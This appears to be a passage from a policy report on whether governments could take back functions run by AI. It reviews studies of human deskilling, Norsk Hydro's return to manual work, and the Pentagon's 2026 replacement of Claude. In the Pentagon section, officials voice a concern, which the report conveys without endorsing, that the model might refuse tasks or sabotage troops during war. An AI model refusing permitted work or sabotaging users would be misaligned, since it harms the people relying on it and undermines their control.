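Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, in examinations also done without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less attentive when it is off. If the researchers are right, even people with decades of experience can lose some of their skill within months.

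But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the patients before and after differed in several ways, and thinks the statistical adjustments probably did not fully remove the effect of these differences. The study also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that workload might explain the fall, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to take more patients from their waiting lists.

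*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. This objection is good for advanced adenomas, whose number hardly changed, but weaker for the total, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination and only just missed statistical significance.

The results with the AI switched on are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, less often than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because those trials compared doctors using AI with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

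### Norway and Japan

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Six were experienced, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study, but the Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

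| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their rate was still slightly higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed. The trial included so few doctors that it could have missed a modest effect, and given its margin of error, the experienced group might have lost up to about five percentage points.

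Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working alone. The Norwegian study is closer to conditions after a takeover, when the AI is off for good. But its last phase averaged results over months, and a government might need good performance in the first week.

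*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared matched patients at a single Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part, many more than in the Polish or Norwegian studies, and notes that the study was not randomised. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

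The Polish result therefore looks more like a warning than an established fact. Even if it is correct, a doctor who finds adenomas in 22 per cent of patients instead of 28 has not forgotten how to do a colonoscopy. Patients would be worse off, and some might develop preventable cancers, but the clinic could keep operating. A state that reclaimed a function and relied on staff whose skills had declined this much would provide a poorer service, with a reasonable prospect of improving it.

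### Learning with an assistant that knows the answers

People who have not yet learned the work are in a different position, because the AI may do the exercises that would have taught them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial run through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the same concepts.

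The programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average, against 67 per cent for those without it. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Anthropic's summary, the gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why a program does not work). The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

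How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, almost as much as the group without AI, and were nearly as fast as the four who let it write everything. These subgroups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone would remember a month later.

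A much larger school experiment had a similar result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues, who gave some of about 1,000 high-school students free use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48 per cent better than the others during practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without GPT-4. A second version of the assistant, which guided students towards an answer, avoided most of this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

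Adults can also do worse at something they already know after using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57 per cent right, compared with 74 per cent for those who had not, and they skipped more problems.

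Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded people who solved very few of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they checked everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. The gap was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had AI. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after the AI was taken away.

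These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The participants had probably got used to quick answers and stopped trying so hard, especially as their pay did not depend on their score. Control-room staff during a takeover would have more reason to try. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cautions that such experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill. But there is some evidence of longer-lasting harm. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barcaui, who found that undergraduates performed worse for some time after doing coursework with AI.

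Some experiments found no harm, and a few found that AI helped people learn. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI advice finished with about 27 discs, compared with 22 for players without it. Both groups did about equally well when they later played without AI. Players who had explained their thinking to the AI on at least 40 per cent of their turns did better in the unaided games, although people who like to think aloud may also be better learners.

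Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The researchers designed it to take students through a problem one step at a time instead of giving them the solution. Beginners in medicine may benefit too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who first trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

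People can therefore learn well from an AI system that makes them do the thinking. But an AI-run entity has no obvious reason to use such a system in its daily work, because stopping to let a trainee work out the next step would slow down unloading a ship or paying a claim.

### Flying by hand and knowing where you are

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so research on them gives a better idea of what long disuse does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were a little rusty but mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised.

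The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Without the moving map, some lost track of where they were or could not decide which navigation step came next. Some also failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots who kept following the flight in their heads while the automation flew seemed to retain these skills better than those whose minds wandered. This suggests that people can keep some of their judgement by supervising actively, but it is hard to stay attentive to a machine that almost never makes a mistake.

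The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how dangerous this can be. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. The aircraft fell for more than three minutes, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling. They also handled the aircraft poorly, at a height where airline pilots almost never flew by hand, so even hand skills may be reliable only in conditions that people have practised.

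If other work is like flying, a test of whether former operators can still carry out the procedures will make a government too optimistic about their skills. They may start the pumps correctly and still fail to notice that a gauge is wrong. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial also had their largest deficit in finding faults, but they had never learned to find them in Trio.

### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

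On 19 March 2019 Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees in 40 countries, discovered that ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, had spread through its network. It hit about 22,000 computers at 170 sites. The company refused to pay, disconnected its plants from one another and told staff to work manually wherever they could. It had to find out at a few hours' notice what they could do by hand.

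How well they managed depended on the kind of plant. The smelters, which make the metal, kept producing at close to their normal rate with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames and car parts had the worst trouble. Its factories make thousands of different products to order, and staff had lost the systems that showed what each customer wanted. Production there fell to about half of normal in the first days. After a week most of the division was back at 70 to 80 per cent, but the unit making building systems was still almost at a standstill. Production was near normal by mid-April. Invoicing and reporting took longer to recover, and the company published its first-quarter results about five weeks late.

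Older workers remembered how to run some of the lines without the computers. The BBC reported that June that people who had retired long before came back to help colleagues work the old-fashioned way, and that many production lines had to stop. The attack cost the company around $70 million, mostly through lost production and sales.

Hydro's plants were not run by AI, and thousands of people who understood aluminium production still came to work each day. They had lost much of their information and some of their controls, but they had to work that way only until engineers restored the computers from backups. A ministry that permanently removed an AI operator would need its staff to run the function indefinitely.

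But Hydro's experience shows that a large organisation can recover a good deal of manual work within days, even after years of relying on computers. Its retired staff could help because the factory still used the machines they had known. If an AI-run entity had rebuilt the factory around equipment that only software could operate, they would have been much less help. Paper order lists would have saved the company a good deal of money. A government that expects to reclaim a function could ask for printed or offline copies of such records long before it needs them.

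### Who will learn the job next

People retire, so a profession keeps its skills only if beginners replace them. Software is the clearest place to watch for trouble because AI already does so much of the work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at more than a quarter in October 2024 and more than 30 per cent in April 2025.

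Both companies sell AI and measured their own use of it. The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence of who decided what to build, or who found the mistake when the code failed. Engineers who check what the AI has written may keep much of their skill, as the more attentive pilots did. But most of the people now checking Claude's code learned to program by writing their own, and their successors may not learn that way.

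Using AI can also spread knowledge. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 37 per cent described doing work that had been beyond their reach. They had learned new skills with AI's help and had written down their own tacit knowledge because the AI needed instructions and standards. Those notes could be useful to a later operator. However, the survey relies on developers' own accounts, and people who finish a task with AI can easily overestimate how much of it they could repeat alone.

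Young people may also be getting fewer chances to start. Using American payroll records, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. One would expect this pattern if employers kept their experienced staff and gave AI the tasks they used to give beginners.

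Employers may have stopped hiring for reasons other than AI. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back before most of them had any useful AI. A firm that wants to shrink without dismissing anyone usually stops recruiting first, which hurts the young most. In the first version of their study, in 2025, the economists found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and when they compared jobs within the same company. These results weaken the rival explanation but don't rule it out, since exposed jobs might be more sensitive to a downturn for reasons unrelated to AI.

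For a state's operating capacity, how long a drop in hiring lasts matters more than its cause. The profession loses a few years' intake if hiring recovers when interest rates fall, but if AI is the reason, the gap could widen every year. It may also go unnoticed for a long time, because output can look excellent as long as the older staff remain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies collect on AI use mostly record how people apply skills they already have, and seldom whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

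### Rusty, rare or never learned

A government that hears "nobody can do this any more" needs to find out whether people lack practice or training, because the remedies are quite different.

Rusty skills are the easiest to recover. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, recommends giving people back the practice that AI took away, which it calls the most straightforward remedy in principle. The cases of the Norwegian doctors and Hydro's pensioners suggest that experienced people can return to a reasonable standard fairly soon. The main danger is in the first weeks, when they are likely to be slow to spot faults and may not realise it. An extra person on each shift whose only job is to question the readings would help.

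When a few people still have the skill and use it regularly, the difficulty is having enough of them to run the service, train newcomers and get adequate rest. Egypt managed with seven pilots qualified for the largest ships because it could recruit sailors who already knew most of the job. A small group is also easy to lose, because another employer can break it up by hiring away three or four members. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, a philosophical essay without data, adds that a society can keep a handful of experts and still leave everyone else unable to question what a system does.

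If people never learned the skill, the state must train staff from the beginning, which can take years for demanding work. The Fogbank engineers had to relearn a process with few of its former makers to consult. The best training tool might be the AI system the state has just removed, provided the state has kept a working copy and uses it as the Harvard researchers used theirs, to make students solve problems themselves. Trainees who asked the system for the answer every time would learn the job poorly, like the programmers who delegated everything.

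Preventing the loss is simpler than repairing it, but it costs money every year. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models mathematically how a firm decides how much human skill to keep for when its AI fails. Using AI more raises output now but erodes skill the firm may need later. As the AI improves, it fails less often, so the skill is needed less often and becomes harder to maintain. The paper lists ways institutions keep people in practice, such as requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases without AI or to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's.

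The firm in this model plans only for its own breakdowns. A company running a port with AI might sensibly keep only enough skilled people to get through a two-day failure, since it gains nothing by preparing for its own removal. If the government wants enough people to run the port for a year, it will have to either pay for them itself or require the company to keep them in practice.

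## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, removed Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, which it was using in a war. President Donald Trump ordered the removal on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Pentagon had six months to finish and took a little over seven. It replaced Claude with other companies' models for most purposes, so the episode shows much more about whether a government can withdraw a particular AI system it relies on than about whether it could manage without AI.

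Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, the company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited what Anthropic feared, and that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. CBS News reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, offered to acknowledge the existing restrictions in writing, but Anthropic said the offer came with "legalese" that would have let the military ignore them. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of seeking "veto power" over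 military operations.

Officials had also begun to worry about how much they depended on one company. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model approved for use on classified networks. In January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a threat to its access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software failed or refused a task in the next fight, as Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. The military had no second model ready. Michael conceded that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", partly because its rivals had made less effort to place engineers with the department.

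### The order and the memo

Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others already using it six months. Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service" (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). He also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops contractors from using its products in military work. The government had previously reserved that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

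On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo implementing the order. It gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in their Pentagon work (memo obtained by CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

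Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The requesting office also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Almost every office in a department this large can argue that its tools are essential, so the removal might never have ended if commanders could have exempted themselves.

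The department also had to find out where Claude was being used. It ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, according to a 19 March Reuters story in Military Times. A weapons maker's programmers could easily have been using Claude to write code without anyone at the Pentagon knowing.

A week after that story, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the supply-chain designation. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, Albergotti, 2026). She was explaining why such a severe label looked like retaliation, and her legal argument was persuasive. The department had the right to stop using Claude, but it had already been trying to for a month, and troops were still using it in operations against Iran.

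### What Claude did in Maven

Claude was probably hardest to remove from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Analysts use Maven to find satellite images, drone footage and other data. According to a BBC report of 5 October, republished by MyJoyOnline, this data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and pick out patterns.

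In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent acting on its own. It sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Of the five parts of operating capacity, Claude supplied some of the labour and perhaps some of the judgement. The staff, records and underlying software did not depend on Anthropic.

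But Claude and the software around it had increased how much the staff could do. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

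On Sankar's figures, assuming ordinary working days, the planning once took about 4,000 hours of labour and now takes four. He sells the software, so the true saving may be much smaller. Even if he exaggerates tenfold, returning to manual planning would have required about a hundred times as many working hours, or far fewer strikes. The Pentagon was unlikely to choose that for this part of the work during a war.

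The Pentagon did fall back on manual work for some tasks. One official told Reuters in March that staff were searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. An analyst who used to ask Claude a question in plain English had to work out which columns to filter and then read through the results. The official thought the change wasteful but did not suggest that anyone had forgotten how to do the job. The military had been using Claude on classified networks for less than two years, so its staff had had little time to lose skills they had practised for much longer.

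### Why a quick swap took months

Most of the work of replacing Claude was in adapting everything that people had fitted to it. Replacing the model itself was easy. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. Software such as Maven sends text to a model and gets text back, so engineers can redirect the requests to another company's model in minutes.

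Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it contained prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to install another model and then rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

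Prompts often have to change with the model because developers adjust them by trial and error until a particular model gives the right results. Suppose Claude lists every place name in a batch of reports, and a program plots the list on a map. A different model might add a sentence of explanation before the list, and the map would fail to load, which someone would notice within the hour. The new model might instead leave out names with doubtful spellings, and the map would load normally with places missing. To catch such errors, developers have to rerun each workflow on reports for which they already know the right answer.

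Replacements also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took many months.

The department moved faster than Saunders expected. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* reports that Michael said in early May that the department had already deployed models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI and was comparing them with what it had used before. Saunders was probably describing the ordinary procedure, whereas the president and the defence secretary backed this removal. xAI had also agreed to classified use before Trump gave his order. Outsiders can't tell whether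 the department saved time by working harder or by checking less.

Approval took longer on unclassified systems. The department's portal for AI tools, GenAI.mil, already offered Google's Gemini. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT was added only after months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) says that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August, which was four days after Trump's six months had run out.

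Users also had to change their habits. People who work with a model for months learn which questions it handles badly and which answers they need to check. Most of this knowledge is tacit, and some of it becomes misleading when the model changes. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worried that it would get slightly worse during the changeover, because staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the people with the most elaborate workflows, who presumably also got the most out of Claude, to have the most trouble.

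### Why some staff waited

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. One contractor said that the department's career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

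It was reasonable to bet that the removal would be reversed, since the courts might have overturned the designation or the president might have changed his mind. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. The second option takes extra work, because someone has to preserve the old prompts and perhaps maintain two versions of a workflow. A government can reduce this sort of delay by making clear early that it will not reverse its decision, but it then cannot offer a reversal in negotiations.

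Some who complained did not oppose the principle. One senior official described developers' frustration at losing Claude Code but added that they should not have relied on a single tool.

### Using a frozen model in a war

Troops kept using Claude while its replacements were being prepared. Michael explained the arrangement at a Senate hearing, and Senator Mark Kelly's office published the transcript as *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*. When the department designated Anthropic a risk, it stopped accepting the company's updates. It also froze the code and access to it at the cloud provider that hosted Claude, so that nobody could alter the software during a battle.

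Kelly, a former Navy pilot, asked how the department could leave a product in soldiers' hands "one second longer" if it believed the product might sabotage them. Michael pointed to the freeze. Kelly replied that the frozen code must then pose no risk to the troops. Michael disagreed, because Anthropic's restrictions could still be built into it. He said the military was avoiding the uses they covered. His second answer addresses the risk that Claude might refuse a task, but does little to explain how Anthropic might sabotage software it could no longer change. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

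The freeze made sense as a way to manage a handover, though. It let the Pentagon keep using the old system for several months without its maker's help, much as the Navy's old warheads stayed in service while engineers relearned how to make Fogbank. Freezing a model does not reduce its ability to do tasks such as summarising reports. But nobody could fix faults that users discovered after the freeze, and the model did not improve while its competitors did.

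The freeze may not have covered all of Anthropic's tools. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used them, including the Mythos models, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Mythos was newer than the models the department already had on its classified networks, so staff must have reached it some other way. Michael may have been talking only about the classified version of Claude.

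### Had the Pentagon stopped?

Officials, users and Palantir have given different accounts of when Claude's use ended.

| Date | Speaker | Account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael | "About 90%" of the work had moved, and all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" | Vincent |
| The week before 5 October | Former officials, contractors and others, most of them anonymous | Staff still used Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran | MyJoyOnline |
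| 5 October | A Pentagon official | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | MyJoyOnline |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar | The Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact | Stan |

Most of this is consistent. Michael's account comes from Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, in which he also said the department would finish by the end of September. If a tenth of the work remained on 10 September, some people could well have still been using Claude two or three weeks later. Michael did not say whether he meant 90 per cent of systems, users or tasks, and the remaining tenth may have included some of the heaviest use.

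The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that analysts used it there, but Michael said that Palantir's work had moved months before. Both could be right if Palantir had made other models available throughout Maven by the summer while some users kept their old workflows. Or Michael may have been describing the main system while the sources were describing a part that changed later. Former officials and contractors might also have had outdated information.

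Everyone involved had some reason to slant their account. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and wanted the transition to look easy. Sankar told the same interviewer that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Some of the contractors who spoke to reporters had built their work on Claude. The Pentagon made its announcement only when the BBC asked about the continued use of Claude, which gives the BBC's sources some support. Kahn took the delay as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play", but the BBC could not establish why the department had missed its deadline.

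Sankar's claim that there was no operational impact is the least convincing, unless he meant only that operations continued. Analysts had lost time working in spreadsheets, and developers had lost tools. Nobody has shown that the change led to a missed threat or a wrong target, but the public probably wouldn't hear of one during a war.

### What users thought of the replacements

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". In March, however, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both men could have been right when they spoke, since the companies released new models in between.

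Michael's comparison was also not quite fair. If the freeze held, Maven's users were comparing a recent ChatGPT with a version of Claude from March or earlier. Their preference shows that the new system was better than the old one, as the military needed, but not that OpenAI's models were better than those Anthropic could have supplied by September.

Officials who used GenAI.mil gave Vincent mixed reports. One used it for everything he could and refused to look at work from his team that had not gone through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, build agents with it or use it inside an email inbox. Those are mostly faults in the government's platform rather than the models on it, and would have slowed the official down even if the platform had offered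 Claude.

These are the impressions of a handful of people, some of whom have a stake in the answer. The BBC's sources also say that some military departments had begun using OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. This suggests the replacements were at least usable, though staff who were losing Claude had little choice.

### Since October

On 27 August a judge in California struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, according to MeriTalk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

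Meanwhile, the rest of the government has been using Claude more. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of 27 October that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40 per cent discount. Anthropic says about 500 American government organisations now use its models. If the Pentagon reverses its decision, it will be able to hire people from other agencies who know how to work with current versions of Claude. Palantir will also be ready to help, since it still works with Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*).

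Michael also made the 5 October statement slightly less clear in a CNBC interview on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that it was not using Claude for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refused to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have been speaking loosely, but his answer allows for some use elsewhere in the department, which the October statement did not.

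### Replacing one company's AI with another's

The Pentagon was able to replace Claude because other companies made models that could do similar work and wanted the contract. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the blacklisting. By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Egypt had found pilots in a similar way in 1956, by looking for people who already did the job elsewhere. Iran could not find replacements this way because the big oil companies and most governments refused to help. Other AI companies might likewise support one that is in a dispute with a state. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed with the Pentagon even though some of their employees pressed managers to restrict what it could do with their products.

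Some of the companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon were not yet ready to replace Claude. According to SecurityWeek, some of Anthropic's rivals still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work when they accepted the Pentagon's terms. Reflection AI, one of the eight companies, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A government counting its alternatives should include only systems that its staff can already use on the networks where they work.

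The new suppliers also set limits. OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had asked for similar restrictions. Michael told the Senate that every other major company had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the wording of the contracts may give the military more freedom than OpenAI's summary suggests. But the department still depends on outside companies that can set conditions, although it depends less on any one of them, as Michael had said he wanted.

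No public figure exists for what the change cost. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, whose contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. The department had to test and approve new models while it kept the old one running. Staff lost time, and some workflows probably disappeared because nobody thought them worth rebuilding. Saunders called the replacement costly and "a loss of productivity".

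The Pentagon could have reduced much of that cost by preparing for it. An office that keeps its prompts in ordinary files, along with a set of questions and correct answers, can test a new model in days. It can also send a small share of its daily work to a second model, so that some staff already know what mistakes that model tends to make. Both precautions cost money every year, and the second means paying two suppliers for work that one could do. The military had good reason to pay for them by January 2026, when officials realised they had no alternative to Claude, but the order came only weeks later.

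The Pentagon also kept all its staff. Analysts who had read intelligence reports before it adopted Claude were still there, and engineers at Palantir understood the software around the model. The analysts could run the same reports through ChatGPT and judge whether the summaries were good. If a government removed the AI from a port that had operated without human managers for ten years, it might be able to install a competitor's model just as quickly, but it would then need someone who knew enough about running a port to tell whether the new model was doing it properly.

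## Keeping the AI system and changing its owner

A government that reclaims a function from an AI-run company could take over the company, keep the AI running and give it new instructions. This would be the closest counterpart to the Crown's takeover of India in 1858. If it went well, the public would hardly notice, and the government would not need to find people who could do the work by hand.

### Why continuity could be better than in 1858

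A state can copy model weights exactly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they would fit on a large hard drive. The copy includes whatever the model has learned about a job, even things nobody wrote down. When the British Crown took over the government of India from the East India Company in 1858, the administration kept that kind of knowledge only because its officials stayed.

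Nearly half of the Company's European soldiers in effect resigned, and the finance ministers sent to India fell ill. A state that takes over a model avoids both problems. It also pays no pension and can't lose the model to a rival employer. It can keep spare copies in several places and run more of them at busy times.

A government site can run an advanced model that a private company trained. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had agreed to work with Microsoft to install a model there for scientists from three national laboratories. Both companies wanted the installation to succeed, so it is weak evidence that a government could run a system it took over against the owner's will.

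A copied model goes out of date, however. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written under the name jhallard by a former technical worker at a leading AI company, imagines the Pentagon forcing Anthropic to provide a model on the government's terms. It calls the victory "a depreciating asset", because competitors would have something better within three months and capable hobbyists might within a year. This matters a great deal to an intelligence agency competing with others, but less to a port, where last year's model can allocate berths as well as it did last year. Defence against hackers is an exception, since the attackers may be using newer models.

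The state could also replace the old model later, and the cost of doing so keeps falling. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would have cost less than ten million to reproduce in 2026.

### What the state would have to hold

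Woodward and Rogoyski call possession of the weights "necessary but not sufficient". The state would also need computing power, live data, credentials, the surrounding software, and people who can update and repair the system.

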